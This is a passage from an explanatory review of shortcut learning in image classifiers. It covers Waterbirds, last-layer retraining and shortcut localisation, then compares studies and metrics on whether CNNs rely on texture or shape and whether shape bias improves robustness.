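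Unlike the arrows, which are always right, the background in Waterbirds is sometimes wrong. The 240 mismatched pictures keep producing an error signal after the network has learned the background, as did the examples that the 95% feature didn't settle in Shah and colleagues' dataset. A network can reduce that remaining error by learning a better feature or by memorising the exceptions, and starvation alone doesn't determine which it does.

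Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty of (λ/2)ŷ² for each example, where ŷ is the score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The network then can't keep lowering its loss by growing more confident on the basis of one feature. In their equations, the strengths of the features cancel out, so a strong feature no longer holds back a weak one.

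They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the training pictures show blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. On the coloured digits, the method scored 68.4% in the test environment without needing separate training environments. But choosing its settings required access to that test environment, and the CelebA version had four settings to tune. The network trained on coloured digits had still learned colour, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

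### Availability and predictivity

In the example with two weights, both features were equally accurate, and the network favoured one because it was larger in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label in training, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They point out that the "strength" in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory mixes the two.

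Hermann and colleagues independently varied how well a feature predicted the label and how much it was amplified in the network's input. They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that predicted 90% of the labels and a shortcut feature that predicted no more than that. They then compared each network's decisions with those of the statistically best classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat because the shortcut carries information about the label. When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in networks with more layers.

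Models without non-linear units showed little of this bias, plausibly because each feature was wrong on different examples. When no weighting fits every example, a linear model's loss has a single minimum, and doubling a feature's size only halves its weight at that minimum. In the earlier example with two perfect features, many weightings fit the data, and which one the model reached depended on how quickly it learned each feature.

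Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common non-linear type. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network should be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's amplification is at least 24% greater. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size. It rests on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first shows up in a ninth derivative. In one of the experiments with an 85% feature, that feature's amplification was 64 times that of the core feature.

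In pictures, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, enlarging the circle made the network rely more on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than birds do. In their version of Waterbirds, the type of bird predicted 99% of the labels, yet mismatched backgrounds lowered the network's accuracy much more than they would for the statistically best classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on mismatched pictures. These changes altered the network's choices while the background's predictivity stayed fixed, which is good evidence that availability affects which features a network uses.

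Still, "availability" is partly a name for whatever makes a network prefer a feature, apart from how predictive the feature is. It explains the preference only when researchers can measure it in advance, as they can with amplification or pixel count. Nobody has a complete list of the properties that make features available in real photographs.

### Training for the worst group

If we know which groups exist, we can change the training objective. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) tracks the loss in each group and gives more weight to the groups where it is highest. For Waterbirds, this requires labels for both the bird and the background in every training picture.

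Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network in the standard way. They then discard its final layer, which combines the network's features into a score for each class, and train a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers stay fixed. Retraining takes minutes because the new layer is a linear classifier.

| Method | Background or sex labels required | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
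|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | all training and validation pictures | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation pictures only | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Both methods lose about four points of average accuracy on Waterbirds, because the background is informative when it matches the type of bird in 95% of pictures. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training data.

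A cruder method comes close to both. Discarding pictures until all four groups are the same size leaves at most 224 pictures, yet a network trained on such a subset reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group. The networks in these comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably needed few examples to connect the bird features they had already learned with the new labels.

These results date from 2022 or earlier, when last-layer retraining matched the best available methods. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work that needs no balanced set and instead gives more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. Other follow-up work found that the features from standard training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO, which suggests that which features the last layer uses matters more than how the earlier layers learned them.

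It may also be possible to shift the preference without naming any groups. In the theory of Li and colleagues, which feature the network favours depends on how many examples the algorithm uses each time it adjusts the weights. Using the whole dataset each time favours the shortcut, while using small batches favours the core feature, because their randomness lets training escape from the shortcut. In their experiments on coloured digits, the network learned colour early and the digit later, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and random noise in the pictures increased it. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, which may not hold in general. Small batches also can't be a complete cure, since networks normally train on batches and still learn shortcuts.

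### Are the core features missing or only ignored?

The success of last-layer retraining suggests that the earlier layers had represented the bird all along. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey after training. They compared networks that had seen different proportions of matching backgrounds:

| Backgrounds in training | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
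|---|---|---|
| 50% match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| all grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any mismatched pictures, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds. Feature preference is which feature decides the answer when two features point to different answers, while feature reliance is how much accuracy a model loses when we weaken or remove a feature. This network preferred the background, since it got most pictures wrong in its worst mismatched group. But it relied on the background very little, because it was still right at least 94% of the time for each type of bird when the background was removed.

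The last row shows that a low worst-group score isn't always the result of a shortcut. A network trained on grey backgrounds had no opportunity to link water with waterbirds, but it scored only 75.2% in its worst group when tested on real backgrounds. Those backgrounds may simply have made the birds harder to classify. The network trained with 95% matching backgrounds had a close score, so similar scores can have different causes.

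The knowledge of birds could have come from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks with no earlier training. They used pictures like Shah and colleagues', with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image below. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When it matched in all of them, the networks got everything wrong in the worst-performing group of pictures with mismatched halves. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but it was much less successful with cars and trucks.

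This qualifies the earlier work on simplicity bias without contradicting it. Shah and colleagues showed that a feature had no effect on a network's predictions, but the network may still have represented it. Recovering a feature with a new last layer meets only half of Freiesleben's test for attributing a concept to a network, because the feature must also play a role in the network's own predictions. The result with grey backgrounds comes closer to meeting the full test, because the original network, with its original last layer, used the bird when the background was removed.

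Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how the last layer weights features, not in the features themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that shortcut learning is spread over the whole network, with early layers encoding the spurious feature and deeper layers forgetting the core one.

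Their method compares networks that differ only in which layers learn from which data. They make a "clean" dataset, in which backgrounds are random, and a "skewed" one, in which nearly all of them match. They divide each network into six blocks, of which the sixth is the last layer, and train two versions side by side. The versions share some blocks, and the remaining blocks learn from clean data in one version and skewed data in the other. All versions then face the same clean test. This gives two measures:

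- Core feature forgetting is the extra error that remains when the early blocks come from a skewed network and the later ones learn from clean data.
- Spurious feature encoding is the extra error that disappears when the early blocks come from a clean network and the later ones learn from skewed data.

The next table shows the results on Waterbirds with the stronger skew. The last two columns, calculated from Tsoy and Konstantinov's figures for forgetting, give the share of the extra error that disappears when only the last layer or only the last two blocks learn from clean data.

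| Network | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training | Removed by a clean last layer | Removed by two clean final blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 67% | 97% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67% | 96% |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 19.9% | 69% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 80% | 96% |

These numbers mostly support Kirichenko and colleagues. Retraining only the last layer on clean data removes between two thirds and four fifths of the damage, although every earlier layer learned from skewed data. Tsoy and Konstantinov count this share as forgetting in the last layer, but the term is misleading here because the earlier layers still carried the information. The remaining damage is better evidence of forgetting. ResNet-18 still has an error of about 7.5% with the retrained last layer, compared with 2.1% after clean training, so its earlier layers had lost some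 information about birds that a new last layer could not fully restore.

The opposite swap supports Tsoy and Konstantinov. When the first five blocks learn from clean data and only the last layer learns from skewed data, almost all of the extra error disappears in all four networks. A last layer trained on skewed data does little harm unless the earlier layers also learned to make the background easy to use. Since repairing either the last layer or everything before it removes most of the damage, it makes little sense to assign each layer a percentage of the fault.

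The designs differ in other ways that could explain the remaining disagreement. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, last-layer retraining did at least as well as training a network on balanced backgrounds, with worst-group accuracies of 92.9% and 91.9%. About one in 20 of their training pictures had a mismatched background, compared with about one in 256 in Tsoy and Konstantinov's stronger skew, if half of the random backgrounds happen to match. Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured average error on clean data instead of worst-group accuracy. They retrained the last layer on as much clean data as the skewed network had skewed data, while Kirichenko and colleagues used only a small balanced set, so the difference isn't due to a shortage of retraining data.

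Retraining the last layer is not always sufficient, as Kirichenko and colleagues' own result with cars and trucks shows. The findings conflict only if we take their paper's title to mean that it always is. A network can lose a core feature if the shortcut is perfect in training and much easier to learn, and the 2025 results suggest that partial loss is common when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare.

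Repairing the earlier layers directly is difficult because no single block is responsible in every case. When Tsoy and Konstantinov put a small digit in the corner of each picture as a "watermark", the networks encoded it in their early and middle blocks. Most of the encoding took place in the fifth block when they made hair colour correlate with sex on CelebA. Their measures helped predict which blocks would benefit from a different learning rate, but not the effect of changing the penalty on large weights. They recommend choosing such repairs separately for each dataset and network design.

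### What happens when one shortcut is removed?

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require somebody to identify the shortcut, and a photograph may contain several. The theory of gradient starvation implies that removing one shortcut can make the network rely more on another. The first shortcut keeps the error signal low, so the network learns the second slowly. If the first is removed, the error signal stays high until the network learns something else, which could be the second shortcut.

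Two of Shah and colleagues' datasets show this kind of replacement. In one, which also had a simpler feature, networks ignored the five-band features. In the other, the simplest feature had five bands and the rest had seven, and networks relied entirely on the five-band feature. Every feature in these datasets predicted the label perfectly, so none was a shortcut, but the mechanism doesn't require that. Suppose that most pictures of waterbirds also carried one photographer's watermark. A network trained on balanced backgrounds could then rely on the watermark, and its score across the four groups of birds and backgrounds would look excellent as long as the test pictures were watermarked in the same way.

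Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists and a model is right on some inputs and wrong on others, there is always some feature that counts as a shortcut relative to the core one. This result partly reflects their broad definition of a feature, so it does not by itself show that the search for shortcuts never ends. Any property with as many values as there are classes qualifies, so the shortcut can be the model's own pattern of answers. The practical risk comes from shortcuts that are present in a dataset but that nobody has listed.

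### Geometric signs of later failure

A warning of generalisation failure that didn't require a list would help. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for one in how a network arranges its training classes, much as doctors use blood pressure to anticipate illness before they know its cause.

They take the network's activity just before the last layer, where each picture is a point in a space with many dimensions and each class forms a cloud of points. They then ask how few dimensions would be enough to keep the clouds apart. More precisely, they project the clouds onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions, N, at which a flat boundary can still separate them at least half of the time. Their theory gives

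N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds, R their effective radius and Ψ a quantity between 0 and 1 that they call utility. All three measures give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, N is 20. Halving D halves N, so clouds with fewer dimensions are easier to separate.

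Chou and colleagues found that such clouds were a bad sign when they tested networks on classes that had not appeared in training. They trained networks of five designs with many different settings, then fitted a new linear classifier to the unfamiliar classes. Networks with almost identical accuracy on the original classes differed markedly on the new ones, and those with lower effective dimension and lower utility did worse. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had overspecialised, compressing away information that wasn't needed for the original classes.

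They then applied the measures to 20 published network designs, each available in an older version and a newer one with higher accuracy on ImageNet. When the older version had higher dimension and utility, it also did better on other datasets, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. Someone could use the measures to choose between two versions of a network without any data from the new task.

Chou and colleagues connect their result to shortcut learning, but generalising to a new class is a different problem from recognising a familiar bird on an unfamiliar background. Starvation and forgetting give some reason to expect compressed representations in networks that learn shortcuts, because a network that lacks a feature can't spread its classes along it. Waterbirds would be a harder test for these measures, since a network can represent the bird well enough to score 94% on grey backgrounds and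 still base its predictions on the water when it is present.

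## Do image classifiers rely on texture more than on shape?

Waterbirds sets two deliberately chosen features against each other. In ordinary photographs, the competing features that researchers have studied most are an object's shape and its texture, such as a cat's outline and its fur. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so a network that relied on texture would not be using the right features by human standards. It might also generalise worse, since snow or camera noise can hide the fur's pattern while leaving the outline visible.

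Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They could classify pictures with scrambled shapes, but they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. These results did not fit the common view among researchers that successive layers combined edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested whether CNNs relied more on texture or on shape.

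### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested CNNs on silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less often than people did. But the networks had not been trained on drawings and may have failed for that reason alone. The main experiment therefore used pictures that looked more like photographs, but in which shape and texture conflicted.

The researchers took 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They made 1,280 new pictures by combining these through style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave this picture a 64% probability of being an "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a cat.

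Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Leaving out the pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category, the score for people and networks was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Participants classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four CNNs, all trained on ImageNet, chose it 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16) of the time. These figures exclude a substantial fraction of answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither.

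Two control experiments complicate the result slightly. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when asked to ignore shape and report the texture. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced when each picture was an object's silhouette filled with a texture, on a white background.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks used texture because it was enough to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fit together, had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches therefore contain enough information for much of the task.

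To remove texture information, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on the repainted pictures, the patch network had the correct label in its top five only 10.0% of the time, while the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. A CNN can therefore learn to follow shape, and the preference for texture depends at least partly on the training data. The retrained ResNet-50 also scored 82.6% on normal photographs, but this is less impressive because its training started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

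### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of these pictures and of the way people responded to them:

- The texture cue contained more than texture. In a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, the "texture" includes colours and pieces of the chairs' outlines.
- Style transfer put the texture in the background as well as on the object. A CNN adds up evidence from all over the picture, so texture had an unfair advantage.
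- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

The second criticism is plausible because, in the experiments with circles and squares, a feature gained influence by covering more pixels. The third applies only to the human score. The control experiment in which people tried to ignore shape doesn't answer it, because they used the same icons.

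Burgert and colleagues also objected to testing networks on images whose cues conflict. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues disagree, but depend more on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. They did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape (the form of an object's parts). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the test, choosing from a list of category names instead of icons.

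The score is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. In the table, ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are CNNs. The vision transformers divide a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. CLIP is a transformer trained on images paired with text.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
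|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias but rely heavily on local shape. They also find that a modern training procedure more than doubled the accuracy that the same design kept without local shape. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because some modern procedures delete or rearrange parts of the training pictures, which may prepare a network for the shuffled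 test pictures.

It's surprising that shuffling did so much harm. In the earlier experiments, a network restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels ranked the correct label in its top five for 86.4% of ImageNet pictures, so pieces 37 pixels wide should still contain most of the information needed to recognise an object. The standard ResNet-50 may have depended on structures larger than the pieces, which would support Burgert and colleagues. The artificial edges between pieces may also have affected its predictions, a possibility they acknowledge.

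They then trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite image datasets. Most of the medical networks lost substantial accuracy without colour, which makes sense for tasks such as examining skin or stained tissue. The exception was the network for chest X-rays, whose images were already colourless. The satellite networks lost much more accuracy than networks for ordinary photographs when texture was weakened, and they depended less on local shape. Fields and residential areas have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline, so texture is plausibly the right feature for recognising them.

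### Showing one cue alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found problems with both the conflicting pictures and the scoring. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some of the pictures and the texture in others. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If people can't agree on which texture a picture shows, their failure to choose it is weak evidence about their preferences.

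The shape-bias formula also leaves out how often a network identifies the shape or the texture at all. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's score can therefore rise only because it has become worse at identifying textures.

Another problem is that the measured shape bias depends heavily on which labels are allowed. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, but Geirhos and colleagues counted only answers from their 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't on the list, and its second is "cat", the restricted test counts its answer as "cat". Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy on the conflicting pictures was 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all labels allowed, compared with 20% and 30% with the restricted set. Putting these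 averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 pictures of each. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score for each cue depends on where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all its labels:

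sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label).

If the correct label ranks first for one picture and fourth for another, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

On this test, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it, seemed to greatly increase shape preference on the old pictures. On the new ones, it had no significant effect on preference and did not raise sensitivity to either cue.

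The new pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but they measure something different because none contains conflicting cues. "Preference" here means that a network recognises one set of categories by shape better than it recognises another set by texture. If the ten texture categories had been harder, the same network would have appeared to prefer shape. Kim and colleagues chose categories that CNNs could recognise, which makes a score near 0.5 difficult to interpret. They also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each type of training, and some of those expectations are open to dispute, such as the expectation that adversarial training should leave shape preference unchanged.

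### Matching the damage

A different weakness of Burgert and colleagues' method is that accuracy may fall either because a network relies heavily on a cue or because the alteration removed a lot of information. By their measurements, smoothing reduced texture to 52% of its original level, while the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced shape to 18%. These percentages come from different formulas, so we can't conclude that shuffling was the stronger treatment, but there is also no evidence that the treatments were equally strong.

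The human results are ambiguous. People kept 98% of their accuracy without texture and 76% without local shape. This might be because the smoothing filter used to remove texture took out little that anyone needs, or because people rely on shape, as most researchers believe.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure both treatments on one scale. They first showed that the existing measures of shape can't serve as that scale, because moving a picture five pixels to the side changes them considerably even though the object in it is still easy to recognise.

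Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), measures how much an alteration blurs the boundaries between categories. It works as follows:

1. A fixed procedure describes each picture by the strength of its patterns at different scales, in each colour channel and in 21 overlapping regions. Researchers designed this procedure by hand, so no neural network is involved.
2. Standard statistical methods compress the description and find up to 15 combinations of its numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures.
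3. The altered pictures go through exactly the same steps, without any refitting.
4. For each set of pictures, J is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread of pictures within their own categories.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original).

Suppose J is 3 for the original photographs and 1.5 after blurring. The SDI is 0.5, so the categories are half as well separated as before. If some amount of geometric distortion also gives an SDI of 0.5, we can compare a network's accuracy on the blurred and distorted photographs.

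Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, a smooth warping of the picture, to disrupt shape, varying the strength of each. They tested five CNNs on 800 photographs, chosen the same way Burgert and colleagues chose theirs. At similar SDI values, all five lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape after all.

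This conclusion depends on how accurately the index measures lost information. If the handcrafted description underestimates the damage that blur does, a blurred picture will have lost more useful information than a distorted one with the same SDI, and networks will seem to depend on texture when they only lack information. If it overestimates the damage, the bias will be in the opposite direction. Jiang and colleagues report broadly consistent trends with three other measures of separation, but these seem to test the choice of formula more than the choice of features. The procedure also fits up to 512 compressed features to only 800 pictures and uses the same pictures to calculate J(original), so the categories may look better separated than they would in new photographs.

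Blur, too, affects shape as well as texture. At one typical setting, it reduced a measure of texture to 39% of its original value and one of the two measures of shape to 57%. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusions hold only for these treatments, networks, pictures and features.

Matching may not be the main reason their result differs from Burgert and colleagues'. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each treatment, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Replacing both treatments therefore probably explains much of the reversal.

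Both studies used the same two measures of edge structure to assess how much they had disrupted shape. Distortion left these at 0.22 and 0.02 of their original values, and the 6 by 6 shuffle left them at 0.21 and 0.15, so by these measures distortion did at least comparable damage. Yet one ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, while another kept 28% after shuffling. The networks and scoring rules weren't identical, but the gap is large enough that the kind of disruption must matter as well as the amount. Distortion leaves a cat's ear next to its eye, while shuffling can move them to opposite corners with background between them.

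Jiang and colleagues also compared CNNs with vision transformers. This comparison avoids the problem of matching because both kinds of network can be tested on the same altered pictures. The transformers generally kept more accuracy. At the typical settings, they averaged 84% under blur and 84% under distortion, while the CNNs averaged 68% and 72%.

The difference also appeared in predictions of brain activity. Jiang and colleagues used scans of eight people looking at photographs to fit a linear model that predicted each person's responses in the visual cortex from a network's features. Without refitting the model, they then gave the network blurred or distorted versions of other photographs and compared the model's predictions with the responses to the originals. The share of the variation in the responses that the model explained, adjusted for noise in the scans, fell for both kinds of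 network, but less for the transformers.

This shows that the transformers' features were more stable in ways that matter for predicting brain activity. But the people in the scanner saw only intact photographs, so the result doesn't show that transformers process altered pictures as people do. Testing that would require other comparisons between networks and people.

### Preference and reliance

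The main results of the 2018 and 2025 papers don't necessarily conflict, even though their titles do. Geirhos and colleagues measured feature preference, while Burgert and colleagues measured feature reliance, and the two can differ, as they did in the Waterbirds experiments.

A hypothetical network can reproduce both results. It adds up points for each category and picks the highest total. An object's shape is always visible and gives the right category 2 points. Its texture gives 3 points but is visible in only half of all photographs. The network is always right on ordinary photographs, and it remains so without texture because shape alone is enough. Without shape, it recognises only half of the photographs, so its accuracy depends on shape and not on texture. But if it is shown a cat with clearly visible elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2, and the network will choose the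 texture's category in every such picture.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. It can contain small shapes, so a crowd of bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the form of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks, wherever they appear, could therefore be texture-biased in the 2018 experiment and shape-reliant in the 2025 one. Neither result suggests that the standard ResNet-50 depends much on an object's overall outline. It usually ignored the outline when it conflicted with the texture, and it kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle.

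The conflict between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues is harder to explain away, because both measured reliance and used similar photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs' performance drops most when local structure is disrupted, while Jiang and colleagues found that it drops most when fine detail is lost. Deciding between them would require applying all four treatments to the same networks and matching the treatments' strength in several independent ways. Even then, there may be no single answer to how much a network relies on texture, since every method of removing texture also removes something else.

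### Does more shape bias improve accuracy under new conditions?

Geirhos and colleagues thought that networks would generalise better if they relied on shape. They tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Its error score is relative to that of AlexNet, which scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 after normal training and 69.3 after training on a mixture of normal and repainted pictures. Neither network's training included any of the corruptions.

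They attributed the improvement to shape, but one of their own results doesn't fit that explanation. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, yet it scored 77.3, slightly worse than the normal network. It did better than the normal network on most of another set of distortions. Where repainting helped, it could have done so by making the training pictures more varied rather than by making the network use shape.

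Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training networks on edge maps, which are black and white drawings of the edges in a photograph. Edge maps preserve shape and remove texture without adding variety of style. The experiment used 20 ImageNet categories and a smaller network, ResNet-18. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and each scored about 87% on new ones.

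The next table gives the classifiers' answers to 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues, and their accuracy on corrupted photographs. The shape-bias column is calculated from Mummadi and colleagues' counts using the 2018 formula.

| Additional training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
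| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 11 to 46 but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted photographs. The most accurate network was trained on blended pictures and gave only 22 shape answers. Every network trained on repainted pictures was more accurate than the two that weren't. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product.

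They measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, and by that count training on edge maps produces more shape bias than training on repainted photographs. The 2018 formula reverses this order, because the network trained on repainted photographs almost never answered by texture. Kim and colleagues complained about this ambiguity. The main conclusion holds under both measures, since edge maps also more than tripled shape bias by the formula without making the network more robust.

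Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network already had many of the features it needed to classify corrupted images. They kept its filters fixed and retrained only the numbers that rescale the activity between layers, using pictures with the same corruption as the test. Accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43% to 77%. The method requires knowing the corruption in advance, so it isn't a practical remedy. The result resembles the one with Waterbirds, where a new last layer was enough to make a network use the bird.

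The evidence from larger collections of networks is also mixed. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 design and different training. Earlier comparisons had often mixed designs, so a correlation between shape bias and accuracy could have come from the design. They measured four kinds of accuracy:

- On new photographs similar to the training data, networks with more shape bias did worse, and there were no significant outliers.
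- On corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, shape bias didn't predict accuracy among networks without adversarial training.
- On sketches, paintings and other renditions, more shape bias went with moderately higher accuracy among those same networks.
- Against deliberate attacks, the best networks had a shape bias of about 50%, but all of them had gone through adversarial training, which could explain their success by itself.

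Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on all four kinds of test first rose with shape bias and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that neither shape bias nor any other difference from human vision they tested can by itself explain generalisation. They point out that the correlations don't establish causes, and that their adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another.

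The finding that networks with more human-like preferences are worse at ordinary photographs may be an artefact of the old test pictures. When Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s using those conflicting pictures, texture preference went with higher ImageNet accuracy. When they used REFINED-BIAS, shape preference went with higher accuracy, and so did sensitivity to each cue. However, this comparison measured accuracy on familiar kinds of picture, so it doesn't support the claim that shape bias helps in new conditions.

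Whether relying on shape helps a network seems to depend on how the images change. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with more shape bias are usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. The first finding makes sense, because a sketch of a cat keeps the outline but not the fur. The second contradicts the original argument for shape, that noise spoils textures but leaves outlines intact.

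Which cue is more useful also depends on the category. In *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) used a specially balanced version of ImageNet and found that shape is not always the more useful cue. Among Kim and colleagues' categories, an hourglass is easy to recognise from its outline, but brain coral is a rounded lump with a distinctive pattern of grooves, and a network that ignored the grooves could easily mistake it for a rock.

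## Can a feature that people do not use be a right one?

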